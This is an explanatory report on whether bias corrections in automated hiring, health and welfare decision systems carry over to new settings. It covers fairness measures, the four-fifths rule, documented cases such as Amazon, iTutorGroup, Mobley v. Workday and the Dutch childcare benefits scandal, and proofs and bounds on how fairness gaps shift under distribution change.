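# Does bias mitigation carry over? Corrected decision systems in new settings and in real use

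## What bias mitigation is and what it means for it to carry over

Bias mitigation, or correction, is a change to a decision system's data, training, outputs or instructions that is meant to reduce differences in how the system treats groups of people, such as women and men or older and younger applicants. Employers use automated systems to screen job applications, lenders use them to assess borrowers, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will return for a hearing. An organisation that finds such a difference in its system can correct the system, test the corrected version, and use it if the difference has shrunk.

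Developers test a bias mitigation on particular data about particular people, using one or two measures of bias. Real use will differ from the test in some respects. A mitigation *transfers*, or carries over, if the reduction in bias measured in one setting also appears in another.

### From a résumé to a decision

Suppose a company wants software to sort applications for warehouse supervisor jobs. It gathers the résumés of everyone it hired for the job in one city over ten years and labels each by whether the person received a good review after a year. A training procedure finds which résumé features went with good reviews. The resulting model estimates each new applicant's chance of a good review as a score between 0 and 1. The company sets the cut-off at 0.6, and the software recommends everyone who scores at or above it. A recruiter reads the recommended applications and chooses whom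 to interview.

Bias can enter at any of these steps. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) points to how developers formulate the problem, how they collect and measure the data, and which people the data include. The invented company could go wrong in all three ways. It chose to predict reviews, which are a stand-in for good work. If managers rated women more harshly than men for the same work, the model learns that harshness from the marks on the résumés. The data also cover only people whom earlier recruiters hired. If those recruiters hired women only when their records were exceptional, the women in the data resemble few of the women who now apply.

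With problems like these, a model can predict the company's own records accurately and still misjudge the people who apply. Pfohl and colleagues point out that nobody can detect this in the records without knowing how the bias arose. Deleting applicants' sex from the data is a weak remedy, because other features, such as a women's college or a career break, act as proxies for it. Ferrara (2026) says in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that simply blinding a model to group membership fails because of such proxies.

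### Where a correction can go

Developers can intervene before, during or after training. Before training, they can change the data. *Reweighting* gives some examples more weight and others less, so that, for instance, the few women with good reviews count for more. Developers can then train any standard model on the altered data. According to Ferrara, however, altering the data can destroy legitimate and useful patterns, with little assurance about how much accuracy will suffer.

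During training, developers can change what the procedure tries to minimise. In its simplest form the new target is

total loss = prediction error + λ × gap between groups,

where λ is a number the developer picks. At zero the gap costs nothing; the larger λ is, the more accuracy the training will give up to close the gap. Ferrara rates this approach as typically the best trade between accuracy and fairness, but it ties the correction to one type of model.

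After training, developers can change how a model's scores are turned into decisions. *Threshold adjustment* moves the cut-offs, sometimes separately for each group. It needs no retraining, so it suits a system that is already running or one whose inner workings the buyer cannot see, though it can make the outputs less accurate. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also bars US employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests.

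Language models, which produce text in response to written instructions, allow two further kinds of correction. An *anti-bias prompt* is an instruction not to let demographic traits affect the model's decision. An *internal edit* changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, to remove the influence of a trait such as race. An employer can add a prompt in a minute, but needs access to the model's internals to make an internal edit.

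### Measuring the gap

Suppose the company's model has scored 300 applicants from two groups and someone knows which of them would do the job well, though in practice no one ever fully knows this. The last column shows the result for group B after the developers lower that group's cut-off as an exercise.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 | 100 |
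| Qualified applicants | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Qualified and recommended | 80 | 24 | 32 |
| Unqualified and recommended | 20 | 6 | 12 |
| All recommended | 100 | 30 | 44 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that truly has the outcome in question. Here the outcome is being qualified, and the base rate is 50% in group A and 40% in group B. The *selection rate* is the share of a group that the system recommends. Before the correction, it is 50% for group A (100 out of 200) and 30% for group B (30 out of 100). A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For group B, it is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60.

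US regulators use a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*, which treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of *adverse impact*, a selection gap large enough to draw scrutiny under US employment rules. Four federal agencies jointly adopted the rule in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), in the Code of Federal Regulations. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. For example, with only 20 applicants in group B, 8 recommendations would give a ratio of exactly 0.8 and 7 would give 0.7, so a single résumé would determine whether the ratio fell below the threshold. Many studies therefore also require statistical significance before they report adverse impact.

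The rule's official status may change. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job-discrimination law, plans to rescind its copy of the guidelines. *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* (Law360) reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. According to *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (National Law Review, 2026), the agency projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. The underlying statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, stays in force either way, and employers remain liable under it for selection procedures that produce unjustified gaps.

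*Demographic parity* means equal selection rates across groups. In the table it would require 50 recommendations in group B. *Equalized odds* requires equal true positive rates (the share of qualified people whom the system recommends) and equal false positive rates (the share of unqualified people whom it recommends). Before the correction, the true positive rates are 80 / 100 = 80% for group A and 24 / 40 = 60% for group B. The false positive rates are 20 / 100 = 20% for group A and 6 / 60 = 10% for group B. If Ŷ is the recommendation, A is the group and Y is whether the person is qualified, then demographic parity is Ŷ ⊥ A (the recommendation is statistically independent of the group) and equalized odds is Ŷ ⊥ A | Y (the recommendation is independent of the group among people with the same qualification).

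The lower cut-off brings group B's rates to 32 / 40 = 80% and 12 / 60 = 20%, the same as group A's, so equalized odds now holds. The impact ratio rises to 0.44 / 0.50 = 0.88, above the four-fifths threshold. Demographic parity still fails because 44% of group B is selected, compared with 50% of group A. Some fairness measures cannot be met together when base rates differ between groups.

The *false positive share*, which is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, is the percentage of everyone in the group who are wrongly recommended or flagged. After the correction it is 20 / 200 = 10% for group A and 12 / 100 = 12% for group B. The shares differ although the false positive rates are identical, because a larger part of group B is unqualified and only unqualified people can be false positives.

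Which error deserves attention depends on its consequences. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, compare a résumé screen with a criminal court. Wrongly recommending an applicant makes a little extra work for the employer, while wrongly rejecting one ends that person's chances. In court, a false positive can keep a person locked up.

### What can change between the test and real use

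Suppose the company now uses its corrected model in a second city, where group A is the same but only 20 of the 100 applicants in group B are qualified. If the true and false positive rates stay the same, the model recommends 16 qualified and 16 unqualified people from group B. Equalized odds still holds, but the impact ratio is 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64, well under four-fifths.

Most of the reduction in bias carried over to the second city, although the corrected model missed the passing mark there. The uncorrected model, with its rates of 60% and 10%, would have recommended 12 + 8 = 20 people from group B, for a ratio of 0.40. The correction therefore raised the ratio by 0.24 in the second city, compared with 0.28 in the first. Someone who sees only the corrected model's ratio in the new city cannot tell whether the correction stopped working or started from a lower ratio, and many records of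 systems in real use contain only that figure.

The second city changes one part of the *deployment context*, which comprises the people, task, place, time, instructions and surrounding procedure in which a system actually operates. Pfohl and colleagues stress that fairness is not a built-in property of a model and depends on the effects of its use in such a context. A correction may have to survive six sorts of change:

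- New people may apply, with different work histories or a different base rate. Statisticians speak of *distribution shift* when the data a system meets in use differ from the data on which its developers built or tested it.
- The place or time may be new. US employment rules have long allowed for this: the guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations name changes in the job and the labour market as reasons why evidence that a test predicts job performance can go out of date.
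- The task may be new, as when the company reuses the supervisor model to hire drivers or to decide promotions.
- With a language model, the instructions or context may change. Someone rewords the prompt, or pastes in a longer job description.
- An outsider may apply a new measure of bias. A correction that developers tuned to equalized odds can look poor on selection rates, as it does in the second city.
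- The surrounding procedure may change, including the cut-off and what people do with the recommendations.

A change in procedure can undo a correction even when the model and the applicants stay the same. Equal selection rates at a cut-off of 0.6 do not guarantee equal rates at 0.7. Rates are equal at every cut-off only if the whole distribution of scores matches across groups. The federal guidelines similarly warn that validity evidence good enough to justify using a test as a pass/fail screen may not be enough to justify ranking applicants with it.

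The recruiter's choices can also undo the correction. Suppose that in the first city, after the correction, the recruiter interviews 80 of the 100 recommended applicants from group A and 22 of the 44 from group B. The interview rates among all applicants are then 40% for group A and 22% for group B, and the impact ratio drops from 0.88 to 0.55. Selbst and colleagues describe the same problem with judges who receive risk scores. A vendor may guarantee that certain thresholds keep racial disparity below some level, but the guarantee depends on judges following the scores, which they do inconsistently. If judges depart from the scores more often for one group, the guarantee may not hold.

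### The portability trap

Selbst and colleagues use the term *portability trap* for the assumption that a solution built for one social setting will suit another. They trace it to computer science, where programmers value code that works anywhere. Machine learning reinforces this habit by grouping problems by their mathematical form. Predicting who will default on a loan, who will reoffend and who will be a bad employee are all yes-or-no classification problems, so the same tool seems to fit all three. Fairness researchers inherited this habit. Many papers treat a definition of fairness as a module and add it to a standard learning method, and one proposed a "fair wrapper" for any classifier.

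On this account, every such module contains assumptions about the world that may not hold everywhere. One possible assumption is that the recorded data come close to the facts that matter. Another is that the groups are, on the whole, alike with respect to the task. Even two court jurisdictions can have fairness concerns different enough that a system does not transfer well between them. Selbst and colleagues also doubt that technical methods for adapting a model to new data can solve this problem, because those methods represent a new context only as a change in the statistics of features and labels. Those statistics may not reflect a different legal standard or a different consequence for the people rejected.

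The four-fifths rule has itself been carried over, from US employment law to research on fairness. In the law, the ratio is only the first step. The employer may then answer that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the plaintiff may reply that an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative existed. Researchers who adopted the 80% figure as a general measure of fairness left out these later steps. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) objects to this use of the figure and lists the portability trap among earlier warnings about overgeneralisation.

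The portability trap gives good reason to doubt that a correction will work in a new setting until it has been tested there. Some corrections may well rely on features that both settings share, and so carry over. How often corrections fail, and by how much, are questions that need evidence to answer. The available kinds of evidence help with different parts of them.

Case reports and court records can establish that a real system treated groups differently and what its owner did about it, but they cover only the cases that came to light. Proofs can show that a fairness result must hold or must fail under stated conditions, but not how common those conditions are. Experiments on classifiers, models that sort cases into categories, come closest to testing transfer directly, because researchers can keep the correction fixed, change the place or the task, and run the uncorrected model alongside.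 Researchers can do the same with language models, where the corrections are prompts and internal edits. Many of these language model experiments use *paired-application tests*, in which researchers submit applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name. Any consistent difference in outcome must then come from that signal. In both kinds of experiment, the decisions are usually simulated and don't affect real people.

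Records from deployed systems, such as those of the hiring-assessment company pymetrics, involve real applicants and real consequences, but they seldom include an uncorrected version run on the same people. Outside tests of a platform, such as those of Meta's ad delivery, let researchers check a company's correction without relying on its own figures, though they must infer how the system works from its outputs. Legally required bias audits can show selection rates and impact ratios for tools that employers use. An audit that reports one impact ratio for one period can reveal a gap, but it cannot show whether a correction narrowed it.

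## Documented discrimination in automated hiring, screening and public decisions

The strength of the evidence for the best-known cases of biased decision systems varies a good deal. Researchers measured the bias of a US health algorithm directly from patient records. A Dutch regulator formally found that the national tax authority had discriminated. The tutoring company iTutorGroup denied the allegations against it and settled. No court has yet decided the claims against the software company Workday, and the account of Amazon's résumé tool comes from anonymous sources who spoke to a news agency.

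### Amazon's résumé tool

Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported the Amazon case in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), relying on five people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The software consisted of about 500 models, each for a particular job and location. The team trained them on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men.

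By 2015 the team had noticed that the software was not rating applicants for technical jobs neutrally. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on the résumés of male engineers.

Amazon's engineers then edited the models to make them neutral to the terms they had found. This was a narrow bias mitigation, and according to Dastin it did not guarantee that the models would avoid other discriminatory ways of sorting people. That worry was reasonable, because neutralising "women's" does nothing about verbs such as "executed". Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the models often recommended unqualified people and some results looked close to random.

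The episode is weaker evidence of a failed correction than people often take it to be. Amazon published no selection rates from before or after the edit, so nobody outside the company knows how much of the gap it removed. It is also unclear whether the tool kept any woman from being hired. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates.

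### iTutorGroup's age limits

The case against iTutorGroup concerned a fixed rule rather than a learned pattern. The company hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC (2023) alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and that it had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants this way.

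One applicant had in effect run a paired-application test. According to Legal Dive's account of the agency's complaint, the software rejected her immediately when she gave her real birth date. About a day later she submitted the same details with a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview. A single pair would be weak evidence about a model whose scores shift with small changes in a résumé, but it is much better evidence of a fixed age limit.

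No court ruled on whether the allegations were true. The agency filed its complaint in May 2022 and the court entered a consent decree in September 2023, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup*. iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to the rejected applicants. It denied the allegations and disputed that its tutors were employees covered by the federal age-discrimination law.

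The decree requires anti-discrimination training and a new policy, and it forbids the company from asking applicants for their birth dates. If iTutorGroup hires in the United States again, it must also invite the people it allegedly rejected to interview. The company had stopped hiring tutors there by the time of the settlement, so there were no new applicants for the decree to protect. A ban on collecting birth dates would probably disable a rule that reads them, but it would be less effective against a model that had learned to prefer younger people, because the model could rely on proxies such as graduation year.

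### *Mobley v. Workday*

Workday sells software that employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used the software and was rejected every time. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and a graduation year of 1995, so a reader could infer his race and age.

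In the first major ruling, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024), a federal judge accepted in July 2024 that a software vendor can count as an employer's agent, and so be sued, if its tools reject applicants or recommend who should advance. A spreadsheet company would not be liable merely because an employer used its product to sort applicants by birth date. The judge dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed the claims of *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice that looks neutral harms a protected group more than others.

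Workday had argued that its tools varied from one employer to the next, so there was no single practice to challenge. Lin found it plausible that the tools shared a component that discriminated, because so many employers in so many industries had rejected Mobley. At that stage a court must take the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the ruling is not evidence that such a component exists. It does raise the question of transfer in a legal setting, namely whether we can infer anything about a tool's bias at one employer from its bias at another.

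A run of 100 rejections suggests discrimination but cannot establish it as the cause. The plaintiffs say Workday's recruiting software handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance, roughly one in 2,700 people who applied for 100 jobs would be rejected every time. But chances vary widely between people and jobs, and someone who keeps applying for unsuitable jobs can be rejected 100 times without any discrimination.

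In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward as a provisional collective action, which people aged 40 or over could choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the bar for this step as low. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

MLex's *Workday partly loses bid to dismiss US discrimination claims* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Lin kept the age claims but dismissed those under California law and the federal disability law. The plaintiffs rewrote the dismissed claims, and on 22 June she allowed them to proceed. One of the revised claims is that hiring algorithms can treat medical leave, or a pattern that looks like treatment and recovery, as a proxy for illness (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). By early July Lin had refused to let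 Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page.

On 14 September the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the case as a class action. Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, one opposing that request and the other asking the judge to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments. The plaintiffs challenge three features: one compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits an opening, and the third brings past applicants to recruiters' attention. Workday says two companies built these features on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also says there is no evidence that any of the features ever scored the overwhelming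 majority of those who joined the age claim.

Workday is right about some gaps in the plaintiffs' evidence. The data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age, and the expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

Workday also says that people who joined the case report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This does not show whether the tool raised the rejection rate, because people join such a case after employers reject or ignore them. Their declarations would include many rejections from both sets of employers even if the tool had raised the rate. A useful comparison would need all the applicants at both sets of employers, including those who succeeded.

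The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Workday denies wrongdoing, and no court has found that its tools discriminated against anyone.

### The health algorithm that predicted cost

The clearest account of how such bias arose comes from US health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues, 2019) draws on both an algorithm's scores and detailed records of the people it scored, a combination the hiring cases lack. Hospitals and insurers used this commercial algorithm to find patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and easier access to appointments. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

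Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white. At the same score, the Black patients were sicker. Around the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory results also showed that Black patients were sicker, so differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses did not fully explain the gap.

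The fault lay in what the developers had asked the algorithm to predict. The programme was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but need is hard to measure and insurers already hold records of spending. The developers therefore trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs over the next year. Sicker people do generally cost more. But at the same level of illness, Black patients generated on average about $1,801 less in costs per year, partly because they had poorer access to care. If C is cost and H is the patient's level of illness, then on average

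E[C | H, Black] ≈ E[C | H, white] − $1,801.

A Black patient therefore has to be sicker than a white patient to reach a cut-off based on predicted cost. The algorithm did not use race as an input, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients, so anyone who checked it only against actual costs would have found little wrong.

To test the proposed remedy, a different prediction target, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same inputs and changed only the predicted outcome. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

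The researchers then contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which found the same bias in its own national data on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. When the two teams tried a target that combined predicted health and predicted cost, this excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

This is good evidence that the fault was not limited to one hospital. The remedy also looks promising, since changing the target reduced the bias in both the hospital's data and the national data, although the targets were not identical. However, both results came from past records, and the paper does not report what happened to patients at a hospital that had switched to the new version. If doctors using it had chosen different patients for the places they filled at their own discretion, the improvement in the scores might not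 have carried through to enrolment.

Replacing cost with chronic conditions worked because cost was a poor stand-in for need. The same change would make predictions worse if the hospital's finance office wanted to forecast next year's spending, since cost would then be the right target. Where poor patients rarely see a doctor, counts of diagnosed conditions could also understate need, so switching to them might leave much of the bias in place or add a new one. A new target also would not have fixed iTutorGroup's alleged age limits, because they were not predictions.

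The invented warehouse company is a closer parallel from hiring. If the managers' reviews it predicted were biased, the natural correction would be to predict a better measure of good work, but the company would have to find one. Obermeyer and colleagues could use diagnoses and laboratory results that the hospital already held, whereas few employers have a record of good work that does not depend on somebody's opinion. Another organisation can ask, as they did, whether the predicted quantity means the same thing for each group, but it will usually have to work out its own fix.

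### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit claims its officials should check by hand. One of the model's inputs was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021. Unlike the allegations against iTutorGroup and Workday, this is a formal finding by a public body.

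The model was only part of the problem. A parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), described an all-or-nothing approach in which officials reclaimed a family's entire benefit over small errors, such as a missing document or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, and many fell deep into debt. Some had never been selected by the model; fraud investigators had targeted every client of a particular childcare agency. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

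Removing nationality from the model, the obvious change, might have altered which families officials checked, but those they did check would still have faced the same repayment rules. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the officials who reviewed high-scoring claims were not told why the model had flagged them, which left them poorly placed to catch its mistakes. The case is a real example of the problem that Selbst and colleagues illustrate with judges and risk scores.

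### Welfare risk scores in Rotterdam and France

Rotterdam used a similar kind of model from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their estimated risk of breaking the rules. People ranked near the top could face an investigation. The non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model and its training data and published their analysis as *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The model used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' subjective impressions of a person. The reporters varied individual traits and found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could each raise the risk score.

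That analysis shows how the model treated different profiles, but not how many people the city wrongly investigated as a result. The model was also trained on earlier investigations, so its ratings of who was risky depended partly on whom officials had previously chosen to investigate. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, after an outside review warned that some of the data could produce biased results.

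France's national family benefits agency, CNAF, uses a model to assign risk scores to benefit recipients, covering more than 13 million households. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Le Monde* reported in 2023 that the model gave higher scores to people in precarious situations, including single parents and people who worked while receiving a disability benefit. In October 2024, organisations led by the digital-rights association La Quadrature du Net asked France's highest administrative court to stop the agency from using the model.

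Both Rotterdam and CNAF told reporters that they had never tested their models for bias. The two cases therefore show how untested systems behave but provide very little evidence about mitigation, since neither agency had measured a gap to reduce. Amsterdam is a much more useful case for mitigation because it tested and corrected a welfare model, called Smart Check, before trying it on real applicants.

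### Why cases rarely settle whether a correction transferred

Good case evidence can sometimes show how a harm came about. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, traced the bias they found to a single modelling decision. But none of the cases here compares the gap with and without a correction both in a test and in real use, so none can show that a mitigation failed to transfer. The health study comes closest, but its comparisons use only past records.

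Workday says it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, according to a statement quoted in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to give its bias-testing data to the plaintiffs suing it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected them and used the results to give legal advice. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had waived the privilege by advertising its testing in a fact sheet, but the judge disagreed. A vendor can therefore tell customers that it tests for bias and still withhold the results from people who say its product harmed them, although New York City's audit law requires employers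 to publish some figures.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases either. They came to light because an applicant changed a birth date, employees talked to a journalist, or researchers and reporters obtained a model's scores or code. People have little reason to sue or leak when a correction works, and a failed correction may also go unnoticed because rejected applicants seldom learn whether software scored them, let alone how it scored everyone else.

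## Theory: why a fairness result can fail when people or tasks change

Mathematics can show which fairness results must hold after a given change in the applicants and which might fail. Most of the proofs are short. Checking whether their assumptions are true of the people a system will be used on is much harder.

### How the applicants can change

Let X be what a model knows about a person, such as a résumé, A the person's group, and Y the outcome of interest, with Y = 1 for someone who is qualified. Probability theory gives two ways to split up the data for a group:

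P(X, Y | A) = P(X | A) × P(Y | X, A) = P(Y | A) × P(X | Y, A).

The common kinds of distribution shift differ in which of these pieces change:

- In a *covariate shift*, P(X | A) changes and P(Y | X, A) stays fixed. Fewer people in a group might have strong résumés, for example, but a strong résumé is as good a sign of ability as before.
- In a *base-rate shift*, which statisticians also call label shift or prior probability shift, P(Y | A) changes and P(X | Y, A) stays fixed. Fewer people in a group are qualified, but those who are have the same mix of résumés as before, and so do those who are not.
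- In a *concept shift*, P(Y | X, A) itself changes, so the same résumé means something different. This could easily happen if a company reused a model for supervisors to hire drivers.

A simplified version of the invented warehouse company's model has one input, whether a résumé is strong or weak, and recommends everyone with a strong one. In the first city, half of each group has a strong résumé. In both groups, 80% of people with strong résumés are qualified, compared with 20% of those with weak ones. The model therefore satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and *predictive parity*, which requires that the same share of recommended people be qualified in each group. The company then moves to a city where group A is the same but group B differs in one of three ways.

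| Group B in the new city | Qualified | Recommended | True positive rate | False positive rate | Qualified among those recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change (same as group A) | 50% | 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Covariate shift: only 20% have strong résumés | 32% | 20% | 50% | 6% | 80% |
| Base-rate shift: only 20% are qualified | 20% | 32% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Concept shift: 60% of strong and 40% of weak résumés belong to qualified people | 50% | 50% | 60% | 40% | 60% |

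Demographic parity still holds after a concept shift if the résumés stay the same, because selection rates depend only on which résumés a group submits. Equalized odds still holds after a base-rate shift, because error rates depend on the mix of résumés among qualified applicants and among unqualified ones.

Predictive parity holds under the covariate shift here only because the model distinguishes just two kinds of résumé. With finer scores, the people it recommends from group B could score just above the cut-off after the shift instead of well above it, and a smaller share of them would then be qualified. A score stays accurate under any covariate shift if it already equals the true probability P(Y = 1 | X, A) for every kind of person, but few models meet this condition.

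The covariate shift and the base-rate shift both leave group B with fewer qualified people, but they make fairness results fail on different measures. An employer that learns only that group B's base rate has fallen therefore can't tell which of its fairness results still hold.

Changing only the relative sizes of the groups, say from 10% women to 40%, does not affect any of these measures. Each one compares a rate within one group with a rate within another, and those rates stay the same.

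### When base rates move

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, proved that a model that satisfies equalized odds still satisfies it after base rates shift, even if the shift differs between groups, without retraining or new cut-offs. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) had already noted this in passing in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*. Asiaee and Aryan added a proof that a model generally cannot maintain demographic parity under such a shift.

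The reason is visible in the formula for a group's selection rate. If π is the group's base rate, then

selection rate = π × true positive rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate.

Under a base-rate shift, the true and false positive rates stay fixed and only the base rate π changes. Suppose both groups have a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2. With base rates of 0.5, each group has a selection rate of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. If group B's base rate is 0.2 in use while group A's stays at 0.5, group B's selection rate falls to 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The impact ratio is then 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64, as in the warehouse company's second city.

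The false positive shares also separate, to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for group B and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for group A. In a welfare office that flags people for investigation, these are people under suspicion who did nothing wrong. The office could truthfully report that equalized odds still holds while wrongly flagging 16% of one group and 10% of the other. (Amsterdam's welfare model had a base-rate mismatch of its own.)

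Demographic parity survives a base-rate shift only if

change in π for A × (TPR − FPR for A) = change in π for B × (TPR − FPR for B),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. A model that does no better than chance in either group satisfies this trivially, since both sides are zero. In the example, TPR − FPR is 0.6 for both groups, so parity would survive if both base rates moved by the same number of percentage points. There is no particular reason to expect that. In Asiaee and Aryan's simulations, the equalized-odds gap stayed at about 0.03 as base rates moved, while the gap in selection rates grew from almost nothing to more than 0.2.

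This is a good argument for choosing equalized odds when base rates are likely to change, but it depends on P(X | Y, A) staying fixed. Qualified women in the new city must have similar recorded features to qualified women in the old one, which may not be true if the new city has different schools and employers.

The result also applies only to the outcome as recorded. If Y is a manager's review and managers rate women unfairly low, equalized odds with respect to reviews can carry over fully to a new setting while the system still reproduces the managers' bias.

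An, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, explain how equalized odds can fail even when base rates stay the same, if the model's fairness depends on a hidden factor. Suppose the model has the same true positive rate for both groups when people fill in the company's web form, but a rate 30 points lower for group B when a résumé arrives through an agency. Suppose also that agency résumés are equally common in both groups, among both qualified and unqualified people. If 10% of résumés come through agencies in the first city, the overall gap is 0.1 × 30 = 3 points, which a test could easily miss. If 90% do in the second city, the gap is 27 points.

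An and colleagues proved that equalized odds carries over if the model satisfies it at each value of the factor that changes. A company could use this result by testing web-form and agency résumés separately, if it had identified that factor beforehand. The result does not help when the new city has a kind of résumé that the old city lacked, because nothing in the old data shows how the model will treat it.

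### Bounds on how far a gap can move

If a company cannot know how its applicants will differ, it may still be able to say by how much at most. Chen and colleagues worked out how large a fairness gap can become when the shift stays within a given limit. For two groups and a base-rate shift, their bound is

new gap ≤ old gap + L_A × |TPR − FPR for A| + L_B × |TPR − FPR for B|,

where the gap is the difference in selection rates, and L_A and L_B are the most that each group's base rate can move. An accurate model has a large difference between its true and false positive rates, so the bound leaves more room for its gap to grow.

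Suppose the company in the example knows that group A's base rate will stay the same and that group B's will change by at most 0.3. The bound on the new gap is then 0 + 0 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The actual gap is also 0.18 (0.50 − 0.32), so the bound can be exact.

If the company knows only that each base rate could rise or fall by up to 0.3, the bound doubles to 0.36. At worst, group A's selection rate rises to 0.68 while group B's falls to 0.32, for an impact ratio of 0.47. But if both base rates fall by 0.3, the selection rates stay equal and the ratio is 1. A range of 0.47 to 1 is too wide to be of much use to a manager. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this happens because the bound does not account for whether the groups move in the same direction.

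For a covariate shift, each group adds to the old gap an allowance of

√( s × (1 − s) × V ),

where s is the group's selection rate in the test and V measures how much the mix of applicants has changed. To get V, one works out how many times more common each kind of applicant has become and takes the variance of those ratios across the original applicants. When the share of strong résumés in group B falls from 50% to 20%, strong résumés become 0.4 times as common and weak ones 1.6 times as common, so V = 0.36. The allowance is √(0.25 × 0.36) = 0.30, which again equals the actual gap of 0.50 − 0.20.

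The bound is exact here because the model bases its decisions on the feature that changed. Real applications also contain dozens of features that the model ignores. Suppose one of these changes instead, and the share of group B applying by phone rather than computer falls from 50% to 20%. V is again 0.36 and the bound still allows a gap of 0.30, although no recommendation has changed.

To use either bound, an organisation must know which kind of shift it faces, the model's rates for each group in the test, and a limit on the shift for each group. The limit is the hardest of these to establish. Once the company has data on the new applicants, it can run the model on them and count the recommendations without knowing who is qualified. Bounds on selection rates are therefore mainly useful before those data arrive, when the limits are largely guesswork.

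Chen and colleagues tested their bounds on models that use US Census Bureau survey data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. When they applied models from 2014 to the same states in 2018, the base-rate bound overstated the change in the selection-rate gap but was of the right order of magnitude. When they moved models between states, the covariate bound was useful only at some cut-offs. It could indicate a need for further testing, but it would seldom be precise enough to show that a system will meet the four-fifths rule.

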